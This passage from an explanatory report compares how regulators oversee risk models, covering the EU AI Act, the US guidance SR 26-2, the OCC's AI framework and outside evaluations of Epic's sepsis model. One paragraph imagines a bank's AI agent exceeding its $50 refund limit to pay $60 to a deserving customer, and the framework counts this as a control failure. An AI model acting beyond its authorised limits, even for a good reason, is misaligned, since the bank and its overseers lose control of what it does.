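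Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. Overseers must also be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. A lender or hospital that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but the Act does not require them to review each loan or diagnosis. It is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces on camera, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

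The Act also requires more outside checking in medicine than in finance. Suppliers of credit-scoring systems assess their own compliance, while a supplier of high-risk AI in a medical device needs an independent certification body. Lenders must themselves assess a scoring system's likely effects on people's fundamental rights before first using it. The Act also adds a right that could help applicants, who can ask a lender to explain the role of a high-risk system in a decision that seriously affects them, even if a person made the final decision.

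Most of these duties do not apply yet. Credit assessment was due to come under the high-risk rules on 2 August 2026, as the National Law Review notes. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed this to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The regulation gives late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities as reasons for amending the Act.

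Systems already in use on those dates will be exempt from the rules unless their designs later change significantly. Suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the designs do not change. A bank that introduces a score in November 2027 could therefore use it for years without complying. Lenders routinely refit scores to new data, and how long the exemption lasts will depend largely on whether refitting counts as a significant change. Some scores may never come under the Act. Earnest's first refinancing model used variables and weights that people had chosen, and a simple points table of that kind probably does not meet the Act's definition of AI.

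When the EU amended the Act, it kept medical devices under the high-risk rules. It moved machinery to a separate list of products, to which only a few of the Act's articles apply, as shown in the marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026). The Commission can still relax particular requirements for medical AI if medical device law already gives equal protection.

### When human review helps an applicant

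Suppose a woman has 560 points on the scale described earlier, so that five people with her score repay for each one who defaults. The lender needs odds of ten to one. A reviewer who sees only the score has no reason to overrule a refusal, because lending at five to one loses money on average. To justify the loan, the reviewer needs evidence that at least doubles the odds. Such evidence must be at least twice as common among people with her score who repay as among those who default. A new permanent job might be enough, but a payslip confirming the income already in the score would add nothing.

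If a credit score is based on a mistake, such as a stranger's debt in the applicant's file, the remedy is to correct the data and recalculate the score. This is harder when a separate agency calculates the score for the bank, as in SCHUFA's case, because the agency may never see the applicant's papers. A bank employee can believe the applicant and lend despite the score, but cannot correct it, so the applicant may have the same problem at the next bank.

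Reviewers also need to be free to disagree with the score. Guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities require human involvement to be more than token. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. An employee whose manager questions every departure from the score has that authority formally but not in practice. Lawsuits over health insurers' denials of care also raise the question of whether the doctors who sign the denials are free to disagree.

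Lenders can reply that discretion makes decisions less fair, because two people with the same finances should get the same answer. The allegations against Earnest support this argument, since its underwriters had wide authority to depart from the models and seem to have used it unevenly. The argument is a good one against letting staff follow their hunches, but it is much weaker against a reviewer who may overrule the score only based on new facts and must record them.

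Lenders can also object to the cost. If an employee costs €40 an hour, a half-hour review costs €20, which is two months' income from the phone contract in the Austrian case but trivial for a mortgage. The GDPR limits the expense by giving people a right to human intervention without requiring a review of every file. If a lender refuses 200 of 1,000 applicants and 20 of them object, it has 20 files to review. But the people who object are not necessarily the ones the lender wrongly refused, and someone who does not know about an error in her file has little reason to ask for a review. Reviewing one file also would not have revealed the effect of Earnest's college variable.

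A lender can measure whether its reviewers' overrides help by recording each one and tracking the loans. If applicants below the cut-off whom staff approved default less often than one time in eleven, the break-even rate in the earlier example, those approvals were worth making. Overrides in the other direction are harder to judge, because the lender can't observe whether the people it rejected would have repaid. The allegations about Earnest suggest that overrides made outcomes uneven, but they don't show whether loans that staff approved by overriding a model went bad more often than others. The settlement requires Earnest to keep the model's prediction for each application, a record of how it used the prediction, and the repayment history of each loan it makes, which should be enough to find out.

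## How bank regulators expect models to be checked

US bank regulators have long advised banks to compare a model's predictions with what borrowers later repay, as Earnest must now be able to do. This advice is guidance, which describes good practice but does not have the force of law. Examiners, the officials who inspect banks, use it to decide what to ask about. Three federal agencies write it together: the Federal Reserve, the OCC, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many state-chartered banks.

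In April 2026 bank regulators replaced fifteen-year-old guidance on checking models. The new version does not cover generative AI, and in November the OCC gave its examiners a separate framework for it.

### The 2011 guidance

The Federal Reserve and the OCC issued the earlier guidance, usually known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7, in April 2011. The FDIC adopted it in 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

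SR 11-7 advised banks to keep an inventory of every model in use, in development or recently retired. For each model, the bank would record its purpose, the source of its inputs, who had built it and when someone had last validated it. Without an inventory, a bank cannot tell which of its models nobody has tested.

Under SR 11-7, validators assessed a model's conceptual soundness, meaning whether its theory, data and assumptions suited its purpose. A credit score fitted only to homeowners, for instance, may be unreliable for tenants. Validators also compared the model's predictions with actual results, as in VaR back-testing. Once a model was in use, the bank was supposed to keep monitoring it and to review it at least once a year.

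The regulators wanted validators who had neither built nor used the model and had no stake in its approval. They gave banks a fair amount of freedom in how to arrange this. Developers could do some of the testing if an independent person then examined their work critically, and the regulators cared more about what validators did than about whom they reported to.

In the 2011 version of the guidance, effective challenge depended on incentives, competence and influence. A bank can have one of these without the others, and the failures at JPMorgan and Aegon's investment arm involved weaknesses in different ones.

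The same principles applied to models bought from outside, even if the seller kept the code secret. A bank could still ask the seller for test results, run the model on its own customers and compare the predictions with what happened. It was also supposed to plan for losing access to the model.

### What changed in April 2026

The replacement, SR 26-2, keeps most of this vocabulary and would be largely familiar to a bank that already followed SR 11-7. It changes which banks and models are covered and how firmly the agencies word their expectations. In 2011, for example, the agencies said banks should maintain a model inventory. The Federal Reserve now describes an inventory as "common industry practice". SR 26-2 also drops the annual review, and the frequency of checks now depends on the model.

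The agencies expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Smaller banks generally fall outside it, unless they have unusually many or complex models or do business that community banks traditionally do not. The OCC had already eased its expectations for smaller banks in October 2025, when it said it would not give a bank negative feedback solely for how often or how broadly the bank validated its models, as reported in ABA Banking Journal's *OCC to ease examination, licensing requirements for community banks* (2025). It also said that community banks did not have to validate every model annually.

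There is a reasonable case for this, since a small bank with a few simple models does not need a large bank's validation department. But a small bank that buys a complicated credit score from a vendor may be no better able to find a fault in it than the lenders that relied on SCHUFA.

For the banks it covers, SR 26-2 puts more weight on materiality. A model's materiality depends on its purpose and its exposure, such as the size of the loan portfolio it affects. If a bank decides that a model is immaterial, it may only need to identify the model, monitor its performance and watch for changes that would make it material.

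Suppose a bank has 1,000 models and enough staff to validate 200 a year. If it treats them all alike, it validates each one every five years. If it validates the 100 most material models every year, it can validate each of the other 900 only once every nine years. The second plan is probably better, provided that the bank has ranked its models correctly and notices when a minor one becomes important. A model can become more important without being changed, simply because the portfolio grows.

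Ranking models one at a time can also hide a weakness they share. If fifty small models all take borrowers' incomes from the same faulty feed, each may be immaterial on its own, but together they could do serious damage. The agencies therefore advise banks to assess the combined risk from their models as well as the risk from each one.

SR 26-2 states that validation "generally" occurs before a model is first used. An urgent business need may justify using the model sooner. The bank should then pay more attention to the model's limitations, tell the people who rely on it, and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. SR 11-7 also allowed for models that a bank had not fully validated, but the reason it gave was a lack of data or another obstacle to testing. Urgency is a weaker justification because the bank could test the model first but chooses not to wait.

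The agencies also wrote that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review "rather than on organizational structure". JPMorgan's experience supports this, since its reviewers worked outside the office that used the model and still approved it. Rigour is harder to check than structure, because an examiner can read an organisation chart in a few minutes but may have to repeat part of a validation to judge its rigour. SR 26-2 still includes "sufficient independence" in its description of effective challenge, so a bank that let developers approve their own models would not be following it.

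SR 26-2 also narrows the definition of model risk, a change that has been less noticed. SR 11-7 covered adverse consequences in general, including damage to a bank's reputation, while SR 26-2 covers only the potential for adverse *financial* consequences. If a credit score leads a bank to refuse loans to 500 people who would have repaid, the bank loses the profit on those loans, which may be trivial to a large lender. The applicants' own losses do not obviously count. Fair-lending and consumer protection laws still apply, but SR 26-2 gives validators little reason to look for this kind of error on the applicants' behalf.

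SR 26-2 also excludes fixed rules that are not based on statistical, economic or financial theory. A points system for money-laundering alerts, with weights and a threshold that staff chose by judgment, could well be excluded. At the same time, the agencies withdrew their 2021 statement on models used to detect money laundering, and the OCC rescinded its 1997 guidance for examining credit scores. The law on reporting suspicious transactions has not changed, so a bank is still liable for reports it fails to file because of a badly set threshold.

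### What regulators can still do

Under SR 26-2, non-compliance with the guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism". The agencies had already adopted rules in 2021 under which examiners do not criticise a bank merely for departing from guidance, and SR 26-2 cites those rules in a footnote. The same footnote preserves the agencies' power to act on violations of law and on "unsafe or unsound practices stemming from insufficient management of model risk".

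If an examiner finds that a bank has never validated its main mortgage model, she cannot criticise the bank just for failing to follow SR 26-2. She would have to show that relying on the model was itself unsafe, perhaps because the bank uses it to set aside money for bad loans and the model's estimates have been far below actual losses.

A new standard for examiners' findings makes that distinction more important. Examiners can issue a "matter requiring attention" when they want a bank to correct a serious problem. According to Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026), since 2 November 2026 the OCC and FDIC have allowed this only for an actual violation of banking-related law or an imprudent practice that meets their criteria for material financial risk. Examiners do not have to wait for a loss, but a possible future violation is not enough. The Federal Reserve has addressed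 the issue separately.

This standard is hard to apply to an untested model. Because the bank has not validated the model, nobody yet knows whether it is wrong, and an examiner may find it hard to show how much financial risk it creates.

### The OCC's framework for "super intelligence"

Another footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from SR 26-2, describing them as "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies left banks to choose suitable controls under their existing risk management. In May, Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) treated an OCC report on banking risks as a sign that more guidance was coming. The framework followed on 4 November with the OCC's Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026).

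"Super intelligence" is the US government's new name for AI. The OCC (2026), citing an executive order, uses the term for the technologies that US law already called artificial intelligence, together with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The term therefore covers a chatbot that answers questions about account fees, although researchers usually reserve it for systems far more capable than people.

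The framework is a resource for examiners. It creates no new requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Examiners are supposed to consider how AI affects risks the bank already manages, such as bad loans or breaches of consumer law, and banks do not have to treat AI as a separate category of risk. The OCC expects to revise the document regularly. It disclosed that it prepared the text with the help of AI and that a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

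The OCC groups sixteen topics under six pillars: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. Take an AI agent that answers customers' questions and can refund fees of up to $50. Its purpose includes the $50 limit. The risk is what happens if it refunds the wrong people or misstates a fee. A control might be software that blocks any refund above $50. Oversight means somebody watches the agent and somebody is accountable for it. Resilience is the bank's ability to stop the agent, keep serving customers and correct their accounts. Assurance is the evidence from tests and audits that all of this works.

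Examiners might still object if the agent exceeded its limit to refund $60 to a customer who deserved it. The framework, as quoted by Crowell & Moring, treats activity outside the approved purpose as a possible control failure "even when the resulting output or action appears reasonable". This is sensible, because the agent could also exceed its limit for a bad reason.

The main principle is that controls should become stronger as the possible consequences of failure grow, however simple or advanced the technology. The OCC's example is a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions, which may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. The framework illustrates this with four tiers, which Crowell & Moring summarise:

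| Tier | Typical use | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Critical | Acts directly with some or full autonomy; high impact and little chance of reversal | Autonomous payments, real-time credit decisions, release of fraud holds |
| 2: High | Acts directly under human monitoring, or carries great weight in a decision | AI-assisted underwriting, customer messages initiated by an agent, handling of money-laundering alerts |
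| 3: Moderate | Supports a decision, with mandatory human approval; reversible | Summaries of internal documents for credit memos, assisted research |
| 4: Low | Has no access to customer or financial data and takes no direct action | General questions from employees, internal productivity tools |

These are illustrations. The framework has no mandatory formula for scoring a system and no fixed set of controls for each tier, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*. The same tool can fall into different tiers depending on its use. General coding help is in the lowest tier, but coding help that changes internal code or access to data is in the second.

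Real-time credit decisions belong in the top tier because the applicant gets her answer before anyone can intervene. A bank could reverse a wrongful refusal the next day, but by then she might have lost the house she wanted to buy.

The placement has limited reach because the OCC calls its framework "more applicable" to generative and agentic systems and points to the April guidance for other models. That guidance has no tiers and contains almost nothing about a person checking individual results before they take effect. A conventional credit score, which can also refuse people in seconds, could therefore receive less scrutiny on this point than a language model making the same decision.

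### What counts as meaningful oversight

The OCC distinguishes between a human "in the loop" and a human "on the loop". A human in the loop reviews and approves each output before the bank uses it, which is case review. A human on the loop monitors the system while it runs by itself and can intervene. The second arrangement still counts as autonomous use for any output that takes effect before the human notices a problem.

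In either case, the person needs the expertise, information, authority and capacity to evaluate, reject, change or stop what the system does, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”*. The OCC warns against reducing the role to "a nominal click".

Capacity is the easiest of these to overlook. A loan officer who has to approve 60 AI-written memos in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each. If a memo contains 40 factual claims, she has 12 seconds to check each one, including the time it takes to find the right page of the accounts. She cannot check them properly in that time, even if she is expert, well informed and free to reject any memo.

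The OCC's list resembles the conditions for effective challenge, but it omits independence. A loan officer whose bonus depends on the number of loans she makes could satisfy every item and still have a reason to approve a flattering memo. The framework covers independent challenge under audit, but auditors usually review a loan after it has been made.

Records of approvals and interventions can help examiners judge whether oversight works, but they are hard to interpret alone. If a reviewer has approved all of the last 1,000 outputs, either the system made no serious mistakes or she missed them. A bank could check how well she spots errors by adding 20 outputs with known errors to her queue and counting how many she catches.

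### A credit memo, part by part

Loan officers or a committee read a credit memo before deciding whether to lend to a business. Suppose a national bank with $50 billion in assets uses software to prepare one for a chain of bakeries that wants to borrow $2 million. A language model reads the company's accounts and drafts the text. A separate machine-learning model estimates a 3% chance of default within a year and converts that estimate into a rating of 5 out of 10. A spreadsheet divides the chain's yearly cash flow of $600,000 by its yearly debt payments of $400,000, giving a coverage ratio of 1.5.

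The rating comes under SR 26-2 because it is produced by a statistical model, not a generative one. A validator would check the model's calibration on loans from a later period than those used to build it. The agencies accept that examining a model's theory is impractical in some cases, so the validator could also compare its ratings with those of a simpler model and investigate the borrowers whose two ratings differ most.

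The drafted text falls under the OCC's framework. If the language model only summarises documents and a loan officer must approve the result, the use resembles the OCC's third-tier example. If the model also recommends whether to lend, and the committee usually agrees, the use looks more like AI-assisted underwriting, which is in the second tier. If the bank later lets the software approve small loans instantly without a committee, that use belongs in the top tier, even if the software is the same.

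Neither document really covers the coverage ratio, since simple arithmetic is neither a model under SR 26-2 nor AI. The bank's ordinary controls have to catch a wrong formula. JPMorgan's faulty division was different because it was part of a VaR model, which would still count as a model today.

Responsibility for checking the connections between the parts is harder to assign. Suppose the language model treats $300,000 from the sale of a shop as regular income and reports a cash flow of $900,000. The ratio rises to 2.25, and the rating improves if the rating model uses the same figure. Both calculations are correct, and the rating model may have passed every test on figures that analysts entered by hand. SR 26-2 treats the quality of inputs as part of a model's risk, and Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists interdependencies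 among the factors that may affect a system's tier. A good validator or examiner could raise the problem under either document, but if a bank assigns the rating and the text to different teams, neither may check the figure passed between them. The best time to compare that figure with the accounts is before the rating model runs.

US law also requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) notes that one factor in the OCC's tiering method is whether someone can trace an output to a rationale good enough for a refusal notice. A language model can write a plausible explanation for a low rating that may have nothing to do with how the rating model produced it. The bank should take its reasons from the rating model and from what the committee decided.

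Testing the language model also differs from validating the rating. The model may produce different text from the same documents, and its behaviour can change when somebody edits the prompt or the supplier updates the model. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) explains that the OCC therefore considers that validating once may not be enough.

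A model can pass a test and still make many errors. If staff check 300 randomly chosen memos against their sources and find no serious mistakes, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all the memos have one. At 20,000 memos a year, nearly 200 could still contain serious mistakes. The result also applies only to the version tested, so a bank that isn't told when a supplier changes its model might keep citing a test of one it no longer uses. The OCC suggests that banks consider whether their contracts require suppliers to give advance notice of material changes, and whether they have enough rights to test, restrict or stop using a supplier's system.

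The answers would change at a state-chartered bank with $5 billion in assets. SR 26-2 is not mainly for banks of that size, and OCC examiners would not supervise the bank. The Conference of State Bank Supervisors, which represents state regulators, released its own AI framework in September, according to Crowell & Moring. The bakery chain would face much the same risk of a wrong memo at either bank.

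### Britain, Canada and Singapore

British guidance covers a wider range of software than SR 26-2. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published SS1/23 in 2023, and it took effect in May 2024. It applies to banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. Its definition of a model includes methods with qualitative outputs, so a system that produces text can qualify. It also asks banks to consider similar controls for complex rule-based methods that materially affect decisions, so it could cover a points system that SR 26-2 leaves out. Each bank must make a named senior manager responsible for its overall framework for managing model risk, so the regulator knows whom to question.

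Canada's E-23, which the banking and insurance regulator OSFI finalised in September 2025, takes effect in May 2027. It explicitly includes AI and machine learning and covers insurers as well as banks. Like SR 26-2, it lets institutions match their controls to the risk of each model.

In November 2025, Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, proposed guidelines specifically for AI. They would apply to financial institutions generally and cover generative AI and agents. Institutions would keep an inventory of their AI and assess each use by its potential impact, its complexity and how heavily they rely on it. This is close to the OCC's approach, except that the guidelines address the institutions and not just their examiners.

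A survey published in November 2024 by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority suggests why regulators want such inventories. Of the firms that responded, 75% already used AI, and another 10% planned to within three years. Only 34% said they completely understood the AI they used, while 46% said they partly understood it. A third of the uses came from outside suppliers, which probably helps explain why more firms reported partial understanding than complete understanding. Firms described just 2% of uses as fully autonomous, although 55% involved some automated decision-making.

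These figures are two years old and come from the firms themselves. They also don't show whether the people overseeing the other 98% of uses had the time and information that the OCC considers necessary.

### The argument over flexibility

Supporters of the new US approach can point out that not using a good model is also risky. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion piece in American Banker, says that SR 11-7 was designed to fight the risk of bad models and that SR 26-2 also recognises the risk of not using models.

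Suppose a new fraud model would save a bank $200,000 a month and would take three months to validate, so waiting would cost $600,000. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the model has a fault that would cost $10 million, the expected cost of skipping validation is $1 million, and the bank should wait. If close monitoring would catch the fault after $2 million of damage, the expected cost drops to $200,000, and early use looks better. The agencies' exception for urgent need, with its limits and extra monitoring, makes sense in the second case.

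The least reliable number in this calculation is the one-in-ten chance. A bank normally learns whether a model has a serious fault by validating it, and before then the estimate is likely to come from people who built the model or want to use it. They may be too optimistic even if they are honest. An exception for urgency is safer if someone else has to approve it and sets a deadline for the validation.

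Another argument for flexibility is that detailed rules for generative AI would soon be out of date. The OCC can revise a framework for examiners more easily than the agencies can revise a binding rule. Tailoring checks to consequences also avoids spending as much effort on a staff chatbot as on a system that moves money. The Consumer Bankers Association's *The Mythos Moment and What It Means for Banking* highlights how much banks now depend on outside suppliers. It raises the question of what happens when a critical AI provider changes its model or becomes difficult to replace, which no list of approved tests written today would settle.

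An opinion piece in American Banker argues that the April guidance leaves bankers to sort out many concerns about AI for themselves, especially those about agents. It cites a finding by Gallagher Re and MIT that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, while standard insurance policies leave significant gaps in coverage. The percentage is weak evidence of banks' own risk, because few companies used generative AI in 2021 and almost any later count would look large beside it. The complaint about too little guidance is stronger. The OCC's framework answers some of it, but only for examiners at one of the three agencies, and a bank that ignores the framework breaks no rule.

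Banks also have an incentive to spend less on validation, because they see its cost every year in salaries and delayed projects but don't see the losses it prevents. When examiners could press banks to follow guidance, validators had some support in arguing for more time or staff. Validators can still cite SR 26-2, but a manager who wants to cut their budget can respond by citing its statement about supervisory criticism. It is too early to know whether banks are validating less as a result.

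In April, the agencies said they planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" about model risk management and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. It is unclear whether they have done so. Crowell & Moring cites an October Reuters report that all three agencies were asking about banks' AI controls. Regulators may learn a good deal from such inquiries, but borrowers and independent researchers cannot respond to them as they could to a public request for comment.

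## Hospital risk scores adopted before outside testing

Hospitals, like small banks that use credit scores, often get their risk models from a supplier that built them on other people's data. Many US hospitals adopted a score for sepsis, and another for choosing which patients get extra care, before outsiders had published a thorough test of either. Both scores predicted the outcome their developers had chosen reasonably well, but much of the trouble with them came from the choice of outcome.

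### How the Epic Sepsis Model spread

Sepsis is hard to recognise while it is developing. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that it accounts for 1.7 million adult hospital stays a year in the United States and that mortality rises by 4% with each hour's delay in treatment. Software that warned staff a few hours early could save lives, if enough of its warnings were right for staff to keep acting on them.

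Epic Systems released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. The model is a logistic regression that multiplies items in a patient's record by fixed weights, adds the results and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. It recalculates the score every 15 minutes. Each hospital chooses a threshold, and staff get an alert when a patient's score reaches it.

Epic's sepsis prediction model came with the company's records system, which 56% of US hospitals and health systems used in 2021, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Hundreds of hospitals switched the model on. They already had the data and the supplier, so switching it on was probably much easier than testing it.

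Epic built and tested its sepsis model on 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021). Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 in the model's information sheet. It also acknowledged that many alerts would be false. Aquino, in the magazine CAP Today, cites an Epic report in which the positive predictive value was 16% at a low threshold and 50% at a much higher one.

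### What the Michigan researchers found

Wong and his colleagues worked at the University of Michigan, whose hospital system, Michigan Medicine, used Epic's software. They studied the records of 27,697 adults who had 38,455 hospitalisations between December 2018 and October 2019. They counted a patient as having sepsis if the record met the surveillance criteria of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), or if it contained a diagnosis code for sepsis along with signs of inflammation and organ failure within six hours of one another. By this definition, sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalisations, or 7%.

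The model's AUC was 0.63. TechTarget's *Data Questions Sepsis Prediction Models, Predictive Analytics* reported that the model "identifies those at risk" 63% of the time, but this confuses AUC with sensitivity, which was about half that.

Wong and colleagues give enough counts to work this out. With the threshold at 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations and missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis. Subtraction gives the rest:

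| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Not flagged | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. It flagged 6,971 hospitalisations in total, so its positive predictive value was 12%. Staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

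Staff therefore learned little from an alert. A patient's chance of sepsis was 6.6% before anyone looked at the score, 12.1% with an alert, and 5.4% without one. About 95% of patients without an alert did not have sepsis, only slightly more than the 93% of all patients who did not have it.

Eight assessments per case is an optimistic figure because it applies only if staff respond to just the first alert for each patient. The score changes throughout the day, and one patient can cross the threshold many times. If staff reassessed patients at every crossing to find those who would develop sepsis within four hours, they would need 109 assessments for each case, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

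Many of the 843 patients were already getting treatment. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who did not receive antibiotics in time, so the alert might have made a difference in about one of every 38 flagged hospitalisations. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* describes these patients as 7% of the cases that clinicians missed. They were 7% of all 2,552 cases, so the model found a larger share of the missed cases than her wording implies.

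### Epic's objections

Epic disputed the study in a statement quoted by Jercich, saying the researchers had used a hypothetical set-up and left out the analysis and tuning that a hospital should do before using the model. Epic also thought they had picked a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients. A higher threshold would give ward doctors and nurses fewer false alarms.

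The complaint about the threshold is partly right about the 12% figure, which would probably have been higher with a stricter cut-off. But a stricter cut-off would also have caught fewer than 33% of cases, and the cut-off used, 6, was within Epic's recommended range. Changing the threshold could not have improved the AUC. Tuning could have improved it only by changing the model's weights, which were fixed in this version.

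Epic's best argument was that its model could help 183 patients get antibiotics earlier. *The Epic Sepsis Model Falls Short* (Habib, Lin and Grant, 2021), an editorial published with the study, put in-hospital mortality from sepsis at 12.5% to 15%. At that rate, about 25 of the 183 would die, and earlier antibiotics might save some of them. But that depends on a nurse taking an alert seriously after answering 37 unhelpful ones.

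Epic also said that customers had "complete transparency". Hospital administrators could see the full formula and its inputs, and Epic published accuracy figures on a website for customers. This is more than SCHUFA offered the people it scored or the banks that bought its scores. This access helps hospitals that employ analysts, but outside researchers cannot test the formula without a customer's access.

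### Billing codes and the clinician's own suspicion

Karandeep Singh, one of the leaders of the Michigan study, thought his team and Epic had measured different things, not that Epic had made a mistake in its analysis. Epic had counted patients as having sepsis if the hospital billed for it, and billing practice varies between hospitals and departments. It had also dated the onset of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests.

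This definition makes the model's task easier in two ways. If nobody recognises a patient's sepsis, she may never get the billing code, and the model isn't penalised for missing her. A model can also perform well by picking up signs that a doctor already suspects sepsis. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at one o'clock and orders a blood test, then starts antibiotics at three. If the blood test raises the model's risk score at a quarter past one, the rise looks like a warning nearly two hours before treatment, although it only reflects the doctor's own suspicion. The first version of Epic's model even used antibiotics as one of its inputs.

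Another group at Michigan, led by Kamran, checked how much of the model's performance depended on such clues. When they used only scores from before treatment began, the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, according to Dutta and colleagues. HealthITAnalytics reports about 53% for scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Both results are close to chance. Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, suspected that some of the model's inputs "encode" the clinician's suspicion of sepsis.

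The model looked much better when researchers defined sepsis by diagnosis codes. Epic had defended the model by citing a study of about 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina, where sepsis deaths fell after the hospital introduced it. In what appears to be the published version (Cull and colleagues, 2023), the AUC was 0.83, and the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower after the alerts began.

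Dutta and colleagues are rightly cautious about the fall in deaths. Suppose that 20 of every 100 patients diagnosed with sepsis die. If a campaign makes staff more alert and they also diagnose 25 patients with milder cases, all of whom survive, mortality drops from 20% to 16% even though no lives were saved. A before-and-after study that finds its patients through billing codes cannot easily rule this out.

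The model's performance depends on the hospital as well as the definition. A later study covered more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals between January 2020 and June 2022. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A fast pulse and abnormal blood counts are unusual in a patient with a broken leg but common on a cancer ward. The researchers suggested that such models may be most useful at hospitals with less severely ill patients, but sepsis is rarer there, which by itself lowers the positive predictive value.

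### The revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. It replaced the first version's weighted sum with a series of decision trees, each built to correct the errors of those before it. Epic trained it using Sepsis-3, a clinical definition common in research that requires signs of a suspected infection and worsening organ function. Hospitals can retrain this version on their own patients' data.

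Three groups published evaluations in 2026. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it at four health systems that had just started using it. Dutta and colleagues ran it silently at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals, storing the scores without showing them to clinicians. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint, used silent scores from three hospitals in and around Boston. All three used versions of the Sepsis-3 definition:

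| Evaluation | Fitted to local data? | Encounters | AUC per patient | Positive predictive value at about 60% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | Yes | 227,091 | 0.82 to 0.92 | 13% to 26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | Yes | 198,494 | 0.89 | 20% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | No | 31,951 | 0.86 | 14.5% |

Epic's own tests had given an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the developer's results and the outside results roughly agree, probably in part because both now use the same definition of sepsis. When Wong's team ran the old and new models on the same patients, the new one did better at every site. The old model's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its positive predictive value from 7% to 14%.

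Most alerts are still false. At the thresholds Wong's team used, 74% to 87% of flagged patients did not have sepsis. To catch 60% of cases, the University of Michigan had to set its threshold at 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia had to set its at 37. If Michigan had used Emory's setting, it would have missed many more patients without any warning from the software.

The 60% figure also excludes some patients. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if the patient has not yet had a blood count, because those scores are unreliable. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis patients met the criteria within that hour, before having a blood count, so Wong's team excluded them. The model gave useful advance warning for 60% of the remaining 70%, or about 42% of all sepsis cases there, though no software can do much for patients who arrive already septic and have no test results.

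Dutta and colleagues tested the same scores against three definitions of sepsis to measure how much the choice of definition matters. The AUC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3 (5,832 cases), 0.85 under the CDC's surveillance definition (3,881 cases) and 0.94 under a definition adapted from the federal measure of hospital quality (2,366 cases). A hospital could honestly report any of these AUCs as the accuracy of its sepsis model.

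The choice of patients affects the AUC just as much. About two-thirds of the encounters at Mass General Brigham were emergency department visits by people who then went home. Few of them had sepsis, and ranking a patient with a sprained ankle below one with sepsis raises a model's AUC. Among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department, who are the ones a doctor might want advice about, the AUC for Sepsis-3 was only 0.75.

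Tuttle and colleagues raise a more basic objection to the usual way of testing such models. Their calculation of the AUC per patient takes one score from each stay, which is the highest score in the eight hours before onset for a patient who develops sepsis and the highest score of the whole stay for anyone else. Half of the patients without sepsis left within about five hours, so the model had little time to raise a false alarm about them. A nurse on the ward does not know whether or when sepsis will begin and has to respond to alerts as they come.

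Tuttle's team also analyzed each stay hour by hour, taking the highest score from the past two hours and checking whether sepsis began in the next eight. The average AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and only 4% of alerts were right. Wong's team and Dutta's team also tested individual predictions and got better results, with AUCs mostly around 0.75 to 0.86 over periods of four to twelve hours. The results may differ because Tuttle's study did no local fitting or because it used a different averaging method, but the preprint alone isn't enough to tell which.

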